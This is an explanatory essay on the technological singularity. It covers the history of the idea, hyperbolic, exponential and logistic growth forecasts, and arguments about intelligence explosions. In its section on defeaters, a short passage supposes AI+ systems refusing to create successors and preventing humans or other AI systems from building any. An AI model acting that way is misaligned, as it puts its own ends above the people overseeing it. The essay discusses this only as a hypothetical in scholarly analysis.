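# The technological singularity as a forecast, and whether societies might turn away from technological progress

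## What the two forecasts claim

The technological singularity is the forecast that technological change will at some point become so fast, or so far beyond human ability, that nobody living before that point can predict life after it. Most people who make this forecast now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring the singularity about, through machines that take over inventing better machines. An opposite forecast, which has had much less attention, is that people will stop pursuing advanced technology before a singularity happens, because they no longer care to, because too few of them remain, or because they refuse.

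The two ideas appear on the same page of a typescript by Stanislaw Ulam, a draft of his tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and the tribute was published in 1958. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In the sentence just before, he reports von Neumann's fear that civilization might come to value abstract science less, that its present curiosities might die out, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam does not link the two remarks. The fear concerns mathematics and pure science rather than machines, so it is at most an early hint of the opposite forecast,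 since people could presumably go on building computers long after they had stopped caring about theorems.

The word is famous today largely because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join person and machine very closely, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge considered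 insufficient. Without superhuman minds, he thought, the world would get more new technology than it would ever properly absorb.

### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" has since picked up many meanings. Sandberg lists nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and some of them conflict. In one, the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. In another, progress becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. Most usage falls into three groups. Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole advances at a rising pace. An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which machines design better machines, each generation faster than the last, an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. The third claim is that past a certain point, people cannot foresee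 what comes next.

These claims are easily confused, and Sandberg observes that even Vinge's essay mixes several. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, considers the combination essential and thinks every careful account includes acceleration, superintelligence and a break in history. But it is possible to accept some of these claims without the others. Eden himself discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the break, because on a cosmic scale this step matters no more than earlier ones did. Sandberg describes how machines could surpass people without any acceleration. If human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same fixed amount every year, the machines eventually pass us. The crossing may even look like a sudden leap if people are bad at noticing differences among minds much duller than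 their own. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, and each needs its own standard of success.

Accelerating change is the easiest claim to check because it is about rates. The version worth testing is that a broad measure of science or the economy as a whole, such as world output, takes less and less time to double. Showing this for one product is not enough. Sandberg's list also includes plain exponential growth, but on that reading the claim is hardly a forecast, because an economy that grows by two percent a year, and so doubles about every 35 years, already satisfies it.

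An intelligence explosion has two conditions. Machines would have to design their successors without human direction, and each round would have to come faster than the last. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the process can slow down and stop even if it needs no human help. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, a survey of what technology executives were saying in July 2026, that one can at least check the first condition, because a system either is improving its own successor unaided or isn't. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that month that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responded, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Altman had been more careful in an essay a year earlier, where he described only a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished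 it from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously.

The claim that the singularity limits prediction is difficult to test. Vinge (2007) writes in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk, that life after the event is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Eden compares the limit to the event horizon of a black hole, from behind which no signal reaches an outside observer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the comparison. In remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he says that a traveler who glides over the horizon is cut off for good, though everything seems the same to the traveler. If that is right, the claim could come true without anyone being able to tell, and such a forecast is of little use until someone ties it to a measurement.

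One way to test the claim would be to look at the record of forecasters who answer questions about employment, life expectancy or trade five years ahead. The claim would count as fulfilled if the best of them began to do no better than chance on the kinds of questions they used to get right. The fixed span matters because ignorance about the distant future is nothing new, and nobody in 1700 could have described the year 2000.

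People who announce the singularity today seldom say which claim they mean. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is a good example because it is more explicit than most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on October 17, 2026 that "The singularity is here". He predicted that science as a whole would speed up, which is a forecast of accelerating change. But the passage he quoted in support was Vinge's, about superhuman minds and a point at which "our models must be discarded". Faster science would confirm Clark's prediction without settling Vinge's. According to The Week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making such announcements had defined the singularity. Clark did define it, but his definition is much milder than the one in the passage he quoted.

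### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. It gets enormous but never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking because whatever is growing also raises its own rate of growth. An S-shaped logistic curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off under a ceiling.

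The table gives the year in which each curve reaches a given size, using invented numbers. Every curve starts at size 1 and doubles in the first ten years. Each doubling of the hyperbolic curve takes half as long as the one before, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20.

| Size | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 20.9 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 | 34.0 |
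| 16 | 40 | 18.75 | 58.0 |
| 32 | 50 | 19.4 | never |

The hyperbolic entries get closer together as they approach year 20. The doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay on economic history, describes the date of infinity as the date when the doubling time falls to zero.

Sandberg thinks it is too hasty to reject the hyperbolic model only because no real quantity becomes infinite. A model can fit well for a long time and then fail near the critical date, because something it leaves out becomes dominant. On this view, the infinity is a sign that some abrupt change is coming, but it does not show what the change will be.

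The exponential column has the opposite problem. Each doubling looks just like the last, so nothing in the curve marks a year when human affairs break off. This lends some support to the computer scientist Toby Walsh's complaint, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth. They can still name a date, as Ray Kurzweil does with his forecast of about 2045, but they need an added assumption to get it, such as the level at which machines overtake people.

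Up to size 4, the logistic column runs less than a year behind the exponential one, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Somebody living through the early part of an S-curve may therefore be unable to tell that growth will slow. Sandberg gives a reason why knowledge might follow such a curve. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and they get harder to find. Progress would then end even if the people looking were as keen as ever.

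### Turning away

The opposite forecast requires people to turn away from technology, which here means that those who could advance a technology stop doing so for the long term. This can happen through drift, when people lose interest in further progress without any ban or campaign, or through refusal, when a society, government or profession decides to give up or forbid a technology within its reach. Falling populations fit this definition a little awkwardly, because parents who have one child instead of three are making a decision about their family, not about technology. A large enough drop in the number of researchers would still result in drift.

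The word "could" matters in that definition because progress may also stop if the technology doesn't work or if a catastrophe destroys the means of continuing, and in neither case has anybody turned away. Vinge's 2007 talk helps distinguish these cases. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he imagined futures in which it doesn't happen.

He thinks such a future would generally require what he calls the Age of Failed Dreams, in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. Ambitious projects to exploit more powerful hardware fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers then have no use for even more powerful hardware, so manufacturers slow down and chips stop improving, though they have not reached a physical limit. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it lacks new generations of computers to support it.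 By 2040 in this scenario, old enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

The Age of Failed Dreams is a technical failure, and the enthusiasts still want what they always wanted. From outside it could look like a loss of interest, since demand falls and laboratories wind down in both cases. The difference is that in the Age of Failed Dreams, people would surely start again if somebody got the software to work.

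Vinge then follows three paths out of that age. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear powers go back to mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. Environmental stress drives them to it, according to the summary in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), from the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk. One "bad afternoon" the missiles fly, and the survivors, back in the Stone Age, dwindle to extinction. In "The Wheel of Time", disaster and recovery alternate for a long time. Its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost techniques, so people still want technology after each collapse. Vinge found this path much more plausible than the third, the Golden Age.

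Only the Golden Age involves a change in what people want. Population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, everybody has a high standard of living, and education and communication make people wiser than their elites. Vinge likens it to the future described by the biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast an end of progress. But the change is partial, because Vinge's contented people slow down for a long time without giving up progress. They have thousands of years of work to do, catching up on insights that people missed in an earlier, hastier age. Over the longest span their numbers and power rise again, and Vinge supposes that the species would at some point become something greater.

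None of the scenarios in the talk depends on societies refusing the technology, and Vinge's 1993 essay suggests why. He argued that all advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law or custom against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of the result. That may well be too strong, since he offers competition as a general principle and doesn't examine any case in which it met a determined ban. But it does give the first of two tests for a forecast that societies will turn away from technological progress, which is whether every society able to continue would turn away.

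A hypothetical example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a piece of research would take the whole world twenty years at a constant effort, and that progress is proportional to effort. Countries that do nine tenths of the work drop out at the start. If the rest carry on as before, the research takes two hundred years, which most people would call stopping. If the rest double their effort every ten years because they now face less competition, they finish in about thirty-nine years, less than two decades later than if no country had dropped out.

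The second test is whether the turning away lasts. In the exponential column of the table, a twenty-year pause only adds twenty years to every later entry. Nobody can observe whether a change is permanent, so in practice the test has to be about its causes. A ban that rests on one generation's fear, a shortage, or a rival's temporary weakness is likely to end when those do. A change in what people value might last longer, though if interests can change once, as von Neumann's phrase about the "present curiosities" of science suggests, they can also change back.

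## Dating the singularity by extending curves from the past

If historical data have followed a hyperbolic curve, a forecaster can calculate the year in which the curve reaches infinity and propose it as the year of the singularity. People have done this for more than a century with coal, population, economic output and lists of great events, and their dates range from 1921 to 2047.

### A date for infinite population

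Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, calculated that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They started from a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a limited supply of food, so crowding slows their growth and their number levels off along a logistic curve. People can talk to each other and combine against nature, and the authors guessed that a larger population would therefore grow at a higher rate. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, which reach back about two thousand years, and got

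N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year and N is the number of people. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates is about 7 percent. The .87 points to the middle of November, but the authors put an error of five and a half years on either side of the date, so nobody should take the exact day seriously. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, takes the Friday the 13th to be a joke.

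Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left is nearly constant. The population doubles when the time left has halved, so each doubling takes about half of whatever time remains. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling was due around 1994, another by 2010 and another before 2019. (The article prints 0.445 of the time left as the doubling time. That looks like a slip, since its own equation gives 0.504.)

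The table compares the formula's population figures with the real ones, in billions. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

The forecast did very well for three decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists several follow-ups, including a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds that the population was still ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994, but *Another Doomsday?* (2026), an IBTimes UK news article about the date's arrival, reports that it began falling behind in about 1993.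 Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the break from the curve earlier, to the early 1970s.

These dates are compatible because population size and growth rate are different measures. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In 1968 the formula required only 1.7 percent, so the real population was growing faster than the curve. By 1980 the formula required more than the 2.1 percent peak. The population stayed above the curve until about 1993, but the pattern behind the curve had ended more than a decade earlier. The exact date also depends on the constants in the formula. Korotayev's slightly higher curve follows the population closely up to 1970 but gives 5.8 billion for 1990, already half a billion too many.

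After that, the formula gives impossible rates of population growth. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the world's people, so growth of 14 percent a year would require well over half of them to have a baby every year.

The authors didn't expect this to happen either. They were making fun of both sides in a quarrel about overpopulation. They argued that food production would keep up, so that unless somebody controlled their numbers, people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. The necessary mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family.

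That is roughly what happened. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, as IBTimes UK reports. The technical paper behind the essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), reports a fall from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The population still kept growing because people were also living longer.

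No world authority ever ran a peoplo-stat. The 1960 article mentions proposals for legislation and heavy taxes on large families, but Roodman's model explains the fall in birth rates with an idea from the economist Oded Galor, who thinks that better technology made education more valuable and led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. If Galor is right, population stopped following a curve that had fitted two thousand years of data because families chose to have fewer children, partly as a result of technological progress, long before the world ran out of food or space.

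### Lists of milestones

The historian Henry Adams also tried to date the limit of technological progress. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he took the rate at which coal output doubled, generalized it in 1904 into a "Law of Acceleration", and later extended the law to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Korotayev notes that one version of Adams's calculation gives 2025 and another gives 1921. Coal output that doubles at a fixed rate grows exponentially and doesn't reach infinity at any date, so the date must have come from something Adams added to the coal figures. The 104-year gap between the two results also suggests that the method measures little.

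Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the most influential successor. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that a new technology then takes over, building on the old one and rising more steeply, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. He traces the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and places the singularity in the mid-2040s. Part of his evidence is a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", which shows the time from each milestone in the history of life and technology to the next.

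Korotayev, a researcher in Moscow who studies long-term growth, took one version of this chart and did the mathematics that Kurzweil had left out. The chart uses 27 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. They begin with the origin of the Milky Way and pass through the first mammals, the taming of fire and the invention of agriculture to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Korotayev turned each interval into a rate, so that a wait of a hundred years becomes one milestone per century, and found that the following formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation:

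milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The curve gives about one milestone per thousand years at two thousand years before 2029, and about one per century at two hundred years before. It is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev then repeated the analysis with 20 turning points chosen by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked from entirely different sources, and got 2027.

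Two lists with almost the same curve are weaker evidence than they seem, because the way people make such lists can produce that curve. On the list behind Kurzweil's chart, each milestone is on average a little less than half as old as the one before. Any list with that property gives a hyperbola that ends near the present, whatever the events are. Suppose someone picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so each gap is half the age of the event at its start, and the rate of milestones is always 2 divided by the time before the present. In Korotayev's formula the corresponding number is 2.054. A scholar who picked events this way in 1500 would have found a singularity around 1500.

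People would naturally choose like this because they know the recent past in more detail. Modis's list has a single entry for the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the first trees, the insects and the reptiles, which together took well over a hundred million years, but separate entries for the airplane and the transistor, which appeared about fifty years apart.

Korotayev had similar doubts. He writes that he has many complaints about the two men's choice and dating of events, and that he began to take their work seriously only when their independent lists gave nearly identical formulas. He also points to world population, which followed a curve of the same form up to the early 1970s and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. The two patterns may be linked. In calculations he cites, population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one turning point on Panov's list and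 the next, and the intervals between turning points shrank by about the same factor.

The independence of the lists is weaker evidence than it seems, since two people can consult different books and still both divide the recent past more finely. The link with population is better evidence, but if milestones and population rise together, the failure of the population curve is a reason to expect the milestone curve to fail too. Korotayev likewise sees no grounds for expecting progress to speed up enormously around 2029. He reads the date as a sign of a turning point after which change slows for the long term, and he puts that turn at about 1973 for population and world output. He also attributes much of the agreement on 2027 to coincidence.

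Modis's list of milestones ends around 1995, and the formula puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Each would have to be as important as the industrial revolution. An enthusiast could count advances in AI as these milestones, a skeptic could reject them, and the list has no rule for deciding who is right. Because the forecast depends on what its readers find important, it is very hard to disprove, so the milestone curves are weak evidence for either an acceleration or a slowdown.

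### Ceilings that early data cannot show

Modis himself thinks the curve is logistic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth depends both on how much growth has already taken place and on how much remains, so whatever looks exponential turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. If change were exponential, he writes, 2025 alone would have to bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, for which his list has three, but few people would say that it did.

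The difficulty is to recognize an S-curve before it bends. Compare a logistic curve with the exponential that it resembles at the start. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by p/(1 − p):

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the logistic |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Modis takes a 15 percent gap as the point at which nobody could confuse an exponential curve with a logistic one, and by then the logistic curve's ceiling is only seven or eight times the present level. Historical data are often too rough to show even that gap. With a scatter of 7 percent, like that of the population estimates from 1960, a ceiling more than fifteen times the present level would be very hard to detect.

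Telling an exponential from a logistic curve is even harder in practice, because an analyst doesn't know the original exponential and has to fit one to the same data, which brings the fitted curve closer to the data. Modis shows this with cumulative US oil production. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits about as well as a logistic curve, although by 1951 cumulative production had reached about 20 percent of the ceiling he calculates.

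This is a good argument against anyone who concludes from exponential growth that there is no ceiling, but it applies equally to anyone who claims to know where the ceiling is, including Modis. He thought that internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72 percent of the population and that the European Union would not go much above 67 percent. He expected the rest of the world to climb from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, though he added that poorer countries would eventually go further. Well over four fifths of Americans and Europeans are now online, as are well over half of the people elsewhere. For the number of transistors on a microprocessor, he imposed a ceiling by requiring the curve to flatten out by the late 2020s, rather than finding one in the data.

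His best statistical case is US economic output, which a logistic curve fits three times as well as an exponential by a standard measure of error. But a logistic curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so it can never fit noticeably worse, and a few decades of slower growth are enough for it to fit much better. The result probably shows that growth has slowed, but it doesn't show that growth will stop.

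Kurzweil can reply that ceilings on single technologies don't matter if a new technology always takes over. Modis answers that the series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He may well be right, but someone early on the larger curve couldn't see its ceiling either. Fitting curves can't settle the argument, because both forecasts can fit the same past data.

Modis has another argument that doesn't depend on ceilings. He says societies rein in runaway trends, such as deadly car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation. The fate of the 1960 formula supports his point about population. But car accidents and AIDS are plainly harmful, and people have a stronger motive to stop them than to stop a technology they profit from.

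### World output since the Stone Age

Economic output seems a better measure than milestones because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a revolution. The economist Robin Hanson was the first to study it over such a long span. His 2000 model, as Roodman describes it, treats two million years of output as the sum of several exponentials with different doubling times. Each growth mode exists from the beginning, but a fast one that starts small goes unnoticed until it overtakes the slower ones, and this produces the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson extrapolated from the speedup between modes and projected another with a doubling time of days.

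A sum of a few exponentials is finite at every date, so this model gives no date when output becomes infinite unless ever faster modes keep arriving. An advantage of the model is that it treats the great revolutions as real breaks, which a single curve would smooth out. But three modes give only two speed-ups, which is very little evidence about the size of the next one.

Roodman returned to a single curve but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of the world economy rises with its size, and random shocks push output up or down at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention has lasting effects. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the preferred version in his technical paper, the growth rate, apart from shocks and a constant term for depreciation, is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so that part of the growth rate rises by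 about 46 percent when output doubles.

Roodman used the fitted model to generate thousands of alternative histories. Of twenty that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. The median date for infinite output from that starting point is 1527. For histories that start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years on either side. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is one in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

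No forecast about the world economy deserves that much confidence. The figure assumes that the model has the right structure, and Roodman says that his simulations don't account for uncertainty about this. The sixteen-year range omits the same uncertainty, so it is much too narrow to reflect what anyone knows about the future.

The ancient data are another weakness. The first entry, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is four million people multiplied by $400 a year, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level until about 1800, so the early part of the series is mainly population converted to dollars and is not independent of the population curve that has already failed. The population figures are also partly guesswork. McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, jokingly admit in a passage Roodman quotes that they occasionally "pulled numbers out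 of the sky."

Errors in the early figures probably matter less than one would think. Output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, so an early figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the overall picture. Early doublings must have taken far longer than the latest, which took nineteen years, so the long acceleration is surely real. Its exact shape is less certain, because the first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart, and such sparse data can hardly distinguish one smooth curve from a few separate jumps of the kind Hanson describes.

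Roodman also tested his model against history. He fitted it to the data before a given year, simulated many paths forward, and checked where the next real figure fell among them. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the range of simulated paths. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 are all low. The industrial revolution was faster than earlier history suggested, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. His curve still has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019, compared with under 4 percent between 2000 and 2019.

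It's also noticeable how soon after the forecaster's own time most of the dates fall:

| Forecast | What it measures | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Coal output, extended to thought | 1921 or 2025 | 12 or 116 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | 2026 | 66 |
| Taagepera, 1976 | World output | 2005 | 29 |
| Panov, 2003–05 | 20 turning points | 2004 | about 0 |
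| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing and milestones | 2045 | 40 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | 27 milestones, 20 turning points | 2029, 2027 | 11, 9 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | 2047 | 27 |

On the simplest kind of hyperbola, the time left until infinity equals the length of the latest doubling, so anyone who fits one when doublings take decades will get a date a few decades ahead. If growth then settles at a constant rate, the predicted date moves a year later with each year that passes. Something like this may have happened with world output. Korotayev reports that in 1976 Rein Taagepera calculated 2005 as the year world output would become infinite, and that Korotayev and his colleagues later got the same year from newer estimates. Roodman's date is 2047, but his method differs from theirs, so the later data may not fully explain the change.

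The strongest reply to these objections is that Roodman's curve has a theory behind it. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If labor, capital and skills double, output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output reaches four. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. This triples every input and raises output ninefold, to 36. Standard models avoid this runaway growth only because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever society spends on research.

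On this view, steady growth is what needs explaining. Steady population growth could explain it, but Roodman points out that in the United States population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. He also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one may be only a pause. He doesn't believe output will actually become infinite. The time new ideas take to spread is enough to keep it finite, and when he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the explosion in his simulation turns into a collapse. He infers from the model that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, and that if there is another explosion, AI is its most likely cause.

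Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the roughly 150 years of constant growth in income per person in the leading economies. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After the demographic transition, the shift to small families, higher output no longer led to more people, so this feedback loop broke. That would explain why the hyperbola fitted the past so well and then stopped fitting. It also means that nobody can predict when the acceleration will return by extending the curve, because that depends on whether something other than a growing population can supply the extra ideas.

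## How machines that improve machines could speed up progress

Machines that do research could restore Davidson's broken feedback loop. They might also run it much faster than people ever did, because a program can be copied in minutes, while a researcher takes decades to educate.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagines a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that people would never need to invent anything else.

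Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected one by 2000. Most of the sections that follow are about recall, information retrieval and theories of meaning. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong, though. His definition guarantees only that the machine can improve on what people would build. It doesn't specify how large the improvement is, how long it takes, or whether the next will be as large.

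### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. In his terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

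1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the premise that there will be AI. He argues that if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and intelligent observers exist only on planets where it succeeded. In 2010 he thought human-level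 AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

The step from AI to AI+ needs what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. So his main reason for expecting AI does little to support the next step. Machine learning suits that step much better because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. It is also how developers build today's leading systems.

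The step to AI++ is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the machines are a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, each machine still designs a better one, as Good describes, but the total gain over an infinite number of generations is only about 21 percent.

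Chalmers offers a little evidence for the thesis, pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment and doesn't show whether a long series of gains could be sustained. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, since his argument may largely depend on it.

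In the reply, Chalmers also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects to happen. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns, and that machine design may differ. He may be right, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument proves nothing without facts about returns.

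### Defeaters

Chalmers divides the defeaters into situational and motivational ones. The situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. A global war or a nanotechnology accident could end technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives, and AI systems could also cause a disaster. Energy or money could run out, as resources do in most natural feedback loops, though he thinks the foreseeable energy supply would last for many generations of AI+.

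The motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. As the event comes closer, most people may not want to create such machines, or somebody may stop the work by legal, financial or military means. These closely match turning away through loss of interest and through refusal. Either could happen before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

The machines' own motives also matter in the later stages, because AI+ systems might not want successors. People may have designed them that way, or the systems may realize that successors are not in their interest. They might also prevent others from building any. A believer in the singularity could answer that one AI+ that greatly values creating better AI+ is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first, but if it comes later, the other AI+ systems may be able to control it.

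Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater but adds that it is "not very" likely. Someone can therefore accept all three premises of the singularity argument and expect people to lose interest in advanced AI or ban it, without contradicting Chalmers.

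Neither author offers much evidence on how likely this is. Hutter thinks it is very difficult, though not impossible, to resist technology and market forces politically, and cites the slow progress of climate talks. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. Vinge makes the same point about competition, but Chalmers's conversation shows only that people in the military find this reasoning natural.

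### The loop in numbers

The three premises don't determine how fast the process would be. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 gave a simple argument that it would be fast, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once computers do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series adds up to four years.

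This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. A better model lets the work increase. Suppose that performance grows as cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Then r, the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative effort doubles. To double performance again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, and AI with twice the performance works twice as fast, the time for each doubling changes by the factor

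2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table gives the length of each doubling in months, starting from 12.

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| 3rd | 7.6 | 12 | 21.7 |
| 5th | 4.8 | 12 | 39.4 |
| 10th | 1.5 | 12 | 174 |
| First ten together | 52 | 120 | 642 |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 59 percent more work than the last, but the researchers are twice as fast, so it takes about 0.79 times as long. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and the speed reaches infinity after 12 / (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months. With r = 1, the work doubles whenever the speed does, so growth stays exponential even though no human is involved. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes more than fourteen years.

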